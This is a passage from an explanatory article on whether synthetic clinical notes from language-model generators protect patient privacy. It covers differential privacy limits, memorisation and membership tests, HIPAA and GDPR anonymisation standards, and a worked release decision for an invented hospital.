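Synthetic notes can reveal facts that appear in many patients' records, even when the differential privacy guarantee covers each patient's whole record. If a newborn's notes repeat the mother's HIV status, removing either patient's notes leaves the fact in the data. Similarly, an outbreak at a named nursing home may appear in many patients' notes, and revealing it could identify residents whose own notes were never used.

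The guarantee also does not cover anything the base model had already learned. Sun and colleagues warn that tests on public text therefore underestimate leakage. They used a mostly open model and checked that its initial training data did not include their private collections, but they could not rule out exposure during later, undisclosed training.

Developers sometimes treat real patient data as public. Term2Note trained its term generator on MIMIC-III without privacy noise, so its guarantee covers only the MIMIC-IV notes. Both datasets come from the same Boston hospital, and some patients may be in both. When the developers replaced MIMIC-III with patient summaries from published articles, the results were similar, so a hospital may be able to use such summaries instead of a second set of patient notes.

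Epsilon adds up over repeated releases. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses at an epsilon of 0.1, which together have an epsilon of at most 1. A hospital that published a new synthetic collection from the same notes every three months, each at an epsilon of 2, would reach 8 within a year. Training several generators and releasing the best one also uses the notes several times. The guarantee offers no protection if someone steals the source notes.

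### Errors in the code

Differential privacy is a property of the whole procedure, and a small mistake can invalidate the guarantee without visibly changing the notes. For example, a programmer might clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each note's gradient. One unusual note's influence could then far exceed the limit used to calculate epsilon, and the reported epsilon would be too low.

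Near and Darais compare writing differential privacy software to writing cryptography software in difficulty, and recommend using existing libraries. *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide to private machine learning, notes that many academic papers do not apply differential privacy rigorously. With large language models, DP-SGD alone is sometimes not enough. The guide gives the example of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a hospital built a tokenizer from its source notes, a rare surname could become its own token, and the noise added during training would not hide it.

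A reviewer should ask which library the developers used and check every step that involved the source notes. If an audit gives a minimum epsilon above the value the developers claim, the code or the calculation is probably wrong. An audit that finds no contradiction does not prove that the code is correct.

NIST finalised its guidelines in March 2025, with more precise wording than the draft. NIST hopes the guidelines will help organisations interpret vendors' claims, since there are no established standards for judging them.

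### Identifiers that remained after private training

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private training stopped a generator from reproducing identifiers in their original context. They searched the synthetic MIMIC-III notes for the numbered tags together with one to four surrounding words, and counted how many different combinations also appeared in the training notes. They did the same with the names and organisations in child-protection notes, which still contained real identifiers.

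| Generator | MIMIC-III matches | Child-protection matches |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 16,271 | 4,970 |
| Epsilon 8 | 10,312 | 1,555 |
| Epsilon 4 | 8,934 | 1,434 |
| Larger model prompted with example notes | 3,761 | – |

For MIMIC-III, an epsilon of 8 reduced the number of matches by 37%, and an epsilon of 4 reduced it by 45%. For the child-protection notes, the reduction was about 70%. The child-protection figures are less certain because the paper's appendix gives higher counts (6,307, 2,448 and 2,218), but those counts also fall sharply.

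Ramesh and colleagues interpret the remaining matches as leakage and conclude that standard differential privacy does not adequately protect data this sensitive. They suggest several causes. A rare tag may be made up of common parts. In "Hospital1 18", for instance, "Hospital1" and "18" both appear in many other places, so the model can learn them separately. The base model may already know some of the names. Protecting one note at a time also gives weaker protection to a name that appears in several notes.

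The first two explanations also suggest that many matches may not reflect memorisation. A generator that has learned how MIMIC tags work could combine "Hospital1" with "18" without memorising any note that contains both. Adding a common word such as "at" makes the match only slightly more distinctive. Ramesh and colleagues did not search for identifiers from held-out notes, so the count of 10,312 does not show how many matches depended on the training notes. Amin and colleagues made this comparison for private training at an epsilon of 10 and found that thousands of matching word sequences were consistent with chance.

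The result for the larger model also suggests that the count is a poor measure of privacy. This model had no privacy guarantee and received real notes in its prompts, yet it produced fewer matches per note (0.19) than the generator trained at an epsilon of 8 (0.33). It probably wrote in a style less like MIMIC's and so had fewer matches of every kind.

However, the fall in matches from 16,271 to 10,312 suggests that some of the original matches came from memorisation. The private generator produced slightly more phrases containing tags (390,956) than the generator without noise (369,390), so the fall was not due to fewer tags. Some of the remaining matches could also be real leaks, since an epsilon of 8 allows a lot of leakage.

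A random split by patient would largely settle the question. The researchers would train the private generator on half the patients, then count matches with contexts that belong to only one patient across both halves. Suppose there were again 10,312 matches, each from a different patient. If the generator had learned nothing from individual patients, about 5,156 matches would come from the training half. By the test Amin and colleagues used, 5,281 or more would be significant evidence of leakage. In practice, some patients would have several matches, so the threshold would be higher.

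Researchers could also replace each patient's tags with a long random code before training. The generator could not assemble the right code from common parts, so even a few exact matches would be strong evidence of memorisation.

### Canaries under private training

Ramesh and colleagues also planted four canaries in the MIMIC-III notes, containing an invented name, address, phone number and email address. They ranked each canary by likelihood against 10,000 alternatives, with rank 1 being the most likely.

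| Canary | No noise, not planted | No noise, 100 copies | Epsilon 8, not planted | Epsilon 8, 1 copy | Epsilon 8, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 6,086 | 4,628 | 5,265 | 3,383 | 3,356 |
| Address | 4,565 | 5 | 3,869 | 4,081 | 3,967 |
| Phone number | 1,217 | 1 | 1,522 | 838 | 818 |
| Email address | 1,003 | 1 | 3,174 | 1,457 | 1,410 |

Without noise, the model almost perfectly memorised three of the four canaries after 100 copies. At an epsilon of 8, going from 1 copy to 100 made almost no difference. Three of the canaries ranked higher when planted once than when not planted at all, but this is more likely due to random differences between training runs than to memorisation. If the model had memorised them, 99 more copies should have had a much larger effect.

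Ramesh and colleagues conclude that differential privacy reduced the risk but did not eliminate it for every canary. They warn that the rankings are unstable and depend on the alternatives the canaries are ranked against. The table is more reassuring than their conclusion, but a test with only four canaries is too small to rule out occasional memorisation.

Term2Note's canary test gave a similar result. Three of the five canaries appeared in the synthetic notes without noise, but none appeared at an epsilon of 8, and the reported canary rank fell from 1 to 3,425 out of 10,000. Even if each canary had a 45% chance of leaking, a test with five canaries would find none about 5% of the time.

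### Why an epsilon of 8 or 10 is not enough

Epsilon values vary widely in practice. Near and Darais describe an epsilon of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases, while Sun and colleagues describe 5 or less as giving strong protection in practice. Many organisations have used values of up to 20, but Near and Darais report experiments in which values towards the top of that range did not always provide meaningful privacy.

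Attacks often fail at an epsilon of 8 or 10 even though the formal limit allows them to succeed almost perfectly. One reason is that the standard calculation for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who knows all the other records and sees every update to the model. Someone who reads only the synthetic notes has much less information, so the risk from them is probably well below the limit, but the calculation does not give a separate figure for it.

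At these values, most of the evidence for privacy comes from the failed attacks rather than the mathematical guarantee. A hospital could report that it used noisy training and that its attacks did no better than chance, but not that an epsilon of 8 makes it mathematically impossible to discover whose notes it used. If someone developed a better attack, an epsilon of 1 would still limit it severely, but an epsilon of 8 would hardly limit it.

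Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, argue that developers should test synthetic data before using it, even when the generator has a formal guarantee. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* adds that such tests can overestimate or underestimate the risk unless evaluators first define the attacker. Held-out comparisons and canaries work the same way for private training. If the guarantee covers single notes, it is especially important to combine each patient's notes, because the patients with the most notes have the weakest formal protection.

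NIST's Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, points out that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise. That noise also makes their notes less useful, as the widening gap in error rates between racial groups suggested. A hospital with 20 HIV patients might therefore do better to leave their notes out of the source data than to choose a large epsilon to keep them in.

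## Deciding whether the evidence supports release

A hospital cannot decide whether to publish its synthetic notes from a privacy score alone. Someone has to compare the evidence with a legal standard, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and choose who may read the notes. The main US and European standards use words such as "very small" and "reasonably likely" instead of numbers. Researchers have proposed numerical cut-offs, but most of these are based on precedent, and nobody has shown that they work for clinical text.

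### Two routes under US law

HIPAA lets a hospital share de-identified health information freely. Ren and colleagues compare privacy metrics with HIPAA's two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove the 18 listed categories of identifier and have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical expertise must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small", given who will receive the data. The rule does not define "very small".

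A synthetic note can contain no names or dates and still describe Marian Holt's fall from the organ loft. If the hospital's reviewers recognise her, the hospital probably has actual knowledge and can no longer rely on Safe Harbor. A hospital that never looked would not have that knowledge, so Safe Harbor gives hospitals little incentive to test. Expert Determination suits synthetic notes better because the expert has to consider how someone might identify a patient.

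### The European test

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people they concern by any means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this test in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* to coded data about a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, which an EU agency had passed to another organisation. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same notes could therefore be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for a distant research institute.

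The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has since drafted detailed guidance on anonymisation. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so details may change.

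The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three criteria for anonymity. "No Record Isolation" means that the data contain no unique combination of facts about one person. "No Linkage" concerns whether someone can connect the data to other information about the same person. "No Inference" means that nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not reveal. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

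Several other points in the draft matter for synthetic notes:

- The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero.
- It must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. If one patient is identifiable, the hospital must treat the whole collection as personal data unless it handles that patient's data separately.
- Possible attackers include relatives, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.
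- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical safeguards.
- Producing anonymous data from patients' records is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it.

The draft says synthetic data fails the No Inference criterion if someone can query it with known facts about a person and learn something new and meaningful about them. The draft also lists membership inference among the inferences to check.

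Regulators elsewhere also do not treat synthetic data as automatically anonymous. Pilgram and colleagues quote the UK regulator's 2023 statement that "synthetic data does not inherently provide output privacy". Singapore's regulator warned in 2024 that synthetic data can leak information about people in the source dataset. South Korea's regulator said the same year that fully synthetic data may be anonymous or only pseudonymous, depending on how safe it is found to be.

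### How privacy metrics relate to the law

Ren and colleagues sorted the metrics in 47 papers into six notions of privacy. The table shows how many papers used each notion and how that notion relates to the law. Some papers used more than one. The entries on membership and theoretical bounds draw on the EDPB's draft, which appeared after the survey.

| Notion of privacy | Papers | Legal question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
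|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier removal | 18 | Has the hospital removed the identifiers listed under Safe Harbor? | Whether unusual facts identify someone |
| Dataset membership | 8 | Can someone tell whose records the developer used? | Whether knowing this reveals anything sensitive |
| Attribute inference | 9 | Can someone learn a patient's diagnosis? | Other attributes, since few studies test several |
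| Reconstruction | 16 | Can someone recover the original text or match a note to it? | Other attackers, since most studies simulate only one |
| Semantic inference | 8 | Does the text keep the original's meaning? | Whether anyone could use that meaning to learn about a person |
| Theoretical bounds | 16 | How much can one record change the output? | Which epsilon is low enough |

Identifier removal fits Safe Harbor best, but Ren and colleagues found that test collections rarely have labels for every identifier on the HIPAA list. They also recommend counting an identifier as removed only if the software masked every mention of it.

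Some researchers consider reconstruction among the closest matches to the GDPR test because it simulates an attacker. But simulating one attacker is still weak legal evidence, because different attackers, such as a neighbour or a data company, would know different things. Few studies have compared automated attacks with what human experts can do.

Comparing source patients with held-out patients fits the EDPB's draft particularly well. The EDPB suggests producing the data twice, with and without a person's record, and checking whether an inference works both times, to find out whether it depends on that record. The definition of differential privacy uses the same pair of datasets. Randomly splitting patients into source and held-out groups takes less computation to estimate the effect, because the hospital does not have to train a new generator for each patient. However, a split measures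 the average effect across many patients, so it can miss the few who are exposed.

The attacker's confidence also matters. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff but gets only one right, and cannot tell which. This does not violate the No Inference criterion. An attack on a hospital's notes would be much more serious if it let the attacker correctly identify one patient with high confidence, even if both attacks had the same average accuracy.

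### Where numerical cut-offs come from

The best-known cut-off for re-identification risk is 0.09, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use for published clinical trial documents. It is roughly 1/11, so each combination of identifying facts must fit at least 11 people. The number comes from older rules against publishing statistics about very small groups, not from experiments on how often attackers succeed.

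The result depends on which facts the evaluators count. In Marian's city, about 16 women are 58 and broke a wrist in the past year, so a note with only these details has a risk of 1/16, or 0.06, and passes. If the note also mentions the cathedral organ, the risk is 1. Synthetic notes are a further problem because they may combine several patients or describe nobody. Pilgram and colleagues report that Singapore's guidelines present thresholds from identity disclosure, with the caveat that these may not apply directly to synthetic data.

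For membership tests, the usual cut-off is 0.2. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, tested structured records using a generator from the synthetic data company Syntegra. Their score was:

score = 2 × (precision − 0.5)

Half the candidates were members, so random guessing would score 0. A score below 0.2 means that when the attacker guesses that a candidate was a member, the guess is correct less than 60% of the time. Mendelevitch and Lesh called such a score "very low risk" but did not explain why.

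In *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022) applied the 0.2 threshold from that work to a different score, the adjusted F1 score M. M compares an attack's F1 with the F1 from calling everyone a member. The two scores can differ widely. An attack that has a precision of 0.6 and finds half the members scores 0.2 on the first measure and −0.36 on M.

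The cut-off for M also allows serious leaks. The table shows the share of members that an attack with no false positives could identify while M stays at 0.2.

| Members among the candidates | Members identified with certainty at M = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 58% |

M is lenient when members are common, because calling everyone a member then gives a high F1 while revealing nothing about any individual. El Emam and colleagues calculated M for synthetic versions of seven cancer trials, and all seven passed, with values from −1.42 to 0.05. In one trial, 773 of the 1,310 people in the population were members. By the same calculation, an attack could have identified 66% of those members without error and the synthetic data would still have passed.

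El Emam and colleagues did validate how to set up the test. They simulated attacks on four tabular datasets and found that F1 is accurate only if the share of candidates who are members equals the share of the population that is in the source data. The common choice of 50% can make F1 much too high or too low. When the population size is uncertain, they recommend a low estimate, which raises the estimated risk. Their results cover average risk in tabular data, not worst-case risk.

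Mendelevitch and Lesh proposed two more cut-offs, again for structured records. The first is a 5% risk of attribute disclosure. The second requires the number of exact copies of unusual records to be less than 1% of the number of records in the real dataset. For a hospital with 20,000 source patients, the second cut-off would permit up to 199 copied records.

None of this establishes a safe limit for clinical text. Stomakhin (2025) notes in *Framework for Privacy-Preserving Synthesis of Textual Data* that research on privacy metrics for synthetic data has generally focused on tables. *Membership Disclosure Evaluation for Synthetic Clinical Text Generated by LLM* applied M to notes, but this does not show that M's cut-off protects patients. Pilgram and colleagues' panel was unsure about the 0.2 cut-off and found no established threshold for attribute disclosure. A hospital should therefore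 set its own limits before testing and express them as numbers of patients, which are easier to weigh against possible harm than a score of 0.2.

### A worked release file

Wexcombe General, an invented hospital, wants to publish synthetic discharge notes and has put its evidence into a single file. In its draft, the EDPB asks organisations to keep such a record, including their tests of the data.

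| Entry | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| What was released | 40,000 notes for public download; the generator stays private | Tests of the notes are more relevant than tests of the generator. Anyone could read the notes, including relatives. |
| Split | 20,000 source and 20,000 held-out patients, chosen at random before training; blind baseline AUC of 0.50 | The two groups are a sound basis for comparison. |
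| Fidelity and utility | F1 for ten diagnosis codes is 0.61, against 0.67 with real notes and 0.40 from guessing | The notes keep 78% of the benefit of real ones for this task. This is not evidence of privacy. |
| Copied text | Unique sequences of 11 or more words match 35 source and 29 held-out patients | There is no significant sign of copying. Staff still need to read the matches. |
| Paraphrases | Staff compared 3,000 random notes with the closest source notes and recognised nobody | Recognisable patients are rare, but there could still be some. |
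| Membership | AUC of 0.51; at a strict threshold, the attack flags 28 source and 20 held-out patients | There is no clear leak. The same attack had an AUC of 0.83 on a deliberately overfitted generator, so it can detect one. |
| Inference | Correct diagnosis for 312 of 2,000 source patients and 298 of 2,000 held-out patients | The difference is 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. |
| Epsilon | 8 for each note, with up to five notes per patient | The formal protection is weak. A patient's epsilon could be as high as 40. |

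The results are good, but none rules out a leak. The copied-text test could detect copying only if at least 42 of the 64 matching patients came from the source group. In the membership test, the attack flagged eight more source patients than held-out ones, and the true excess could plausibly be about 20. In the inference test, the true difference could be as high as three percentage points, and the test provides almost no evidence about rare conditions such as HIV.

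The review of 3,000 notes has a limit that is easy to calculate. If a share p of all the synthetic notes describe a recognisable patient, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n = 3/3,000 = 0.1%

In a release of 40,000 notes, the 0.1% limit is 40 notes. This limit assumes the reviewers would recognise every such patient. If they would miss half of them, the limit is 0.2%, or 80 notes. With perfect reviewers, the hospital would have to check 30,000 notes to bring the limit down to four. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours.

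This limit applies to the human review but not to the search for copied text, which covered every note. The hospital should also have staff read the most unusual notes and every note that mentions HIV. This may find patients a random sample would miss, but it does not give a rate for the whole collection.

The file does not justify public release in Europe. Up to 40 notes could describe recognisable patients, and the hospital cannot show that the risk is insignificant for each person, so it should not call the collection anonymous. In the United States, the hospital would also have to search for all 18 categories of identifier before it could rely on Safe Harbor. An expert might reasonably find the risk "very small" if only a few supervised researchers could read the notes, but would have more difficulty saying so if anyone on the internet could.

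### Public release, controlled access or no release

Public release helps the most researchers, but the hospital cannot take the notes back. If someone develops a better attack in five years, they can use it on copies downloaded today. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically because identification tends to get easier, but reassessing a public dataset may reveal a problem that nobody can fix.

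Under controlled access, the hospital approves each researcher, who reads the notes in a secure computing environment and cannot download them. This greatly reduces the chance that someone from Marian's congregation will see her note. In an example from the EDPB, a research institute holds a secured table of patient data. The institute still considers hackers, careless staff and public authorities, but reasonably concludes that people who know the patients are very unlikely to obtain the table. A hospital that publishes its notes cannot rule out that people who know the patients will read them.

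Controlled access does not make identifiable notes anonymous. The EDPB expects the hospital to consider what approved users could work out, and who else might get the data from them. Wexcombe should therefore treat the notes as personal data and keep the protections that the GDPR requires. If it later discovers a leak, it can withdraw the collection and find out who has read it.

The EU is building the European Health Data Space, a system of controlled access to data for health research. TMF's *New TEHDAS2 guideline supports researchers* explains that researchers will work with pseudonymised records in secure environments and export only anonymised results. Brinkmann's *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (2026) offers advice on anonymisation and synthetic data to the organisations that grant access. The advice is not binding, and TEHDAS2, the EU project that produced it, says privacy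 criteria need further harmonisation.

If researchers can use real notes in a secure environment, they have less need for synthetic ones. Synthetic notes could still save time, because researchers could write and test their software on them while waiting for approval, then run it on the real notes. This use needs realistic formatting more than accurate medical relationships, so the hospital could choose stronger privacy protection even if that reduces fidelity.

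Withholding the notes avoids the new risk but gives researchers no new data. A hospital could instead publish notes generated without any patient records, which would be enough for teaching and software testing.

### Is imperfect evidence good enough?

The case for release starts with the harm done by restricting access to data. Pilgram and colleagues cite studies in which getting data took months, and others in which researchers seeking data for meta-analyses obtained it between 0% and 58% of the time. Patients with rare diseases may lose most from these delays, since one hospital seldom has enough cases to study. Asking every patient for consent is often impractical, and El Emam and colleagues point out that patients who consent can differ from those who don't.

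Supporters can also point out that the law does not require zero risk, and argue that the tests assume unusually capable attackers. Stomakhin considers it more realistic to assume that an attacker knows a few individuals and some general statistics. El Emam and colleagues said in 2022 that they knew of no real membership attacks on synthetic datasets, although several public bodies had already released synthetic health data.

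The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker has little reason to announce success and a patient may never learn why an employer rejected them. Most of the public datasets also contained structured records, not notes. Past releases have gone wrong in ways their publishers did not foresee. Stomakhin recalls that in 2006 the internet company AOL published supposedly anonymous search logs from more than 650,000 users, and people used phone listings to help identify some of those users. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such identification cheaper by running attacks and gathering information from public sources.

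Release also raises a question of fairness, since researchers get most of the immediate benefit while patients bear the risk. Ren and colleagues draw on research showing that people judge data sharing by who receives the information and why, as well as by whether it identifies them. Marian might be happy for approved researchers to study a note based on hers but object to finding it on a public website.

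The harm from delay is a strong reason to give researchers access, but a weaker reason to publish the notes to everyone. On this evidence, Wexcombe could reasonably offer controlled access and measure how much researchers gain from it. To make a better case for public release, it could train a new generator with an epsilon of about 1 for each patient, leave out small groups with stigmatising conditions, and repeat the tests on the new notes. If those notes were no longer useful enough for research, the hospital should keep the original collection under controlled access.
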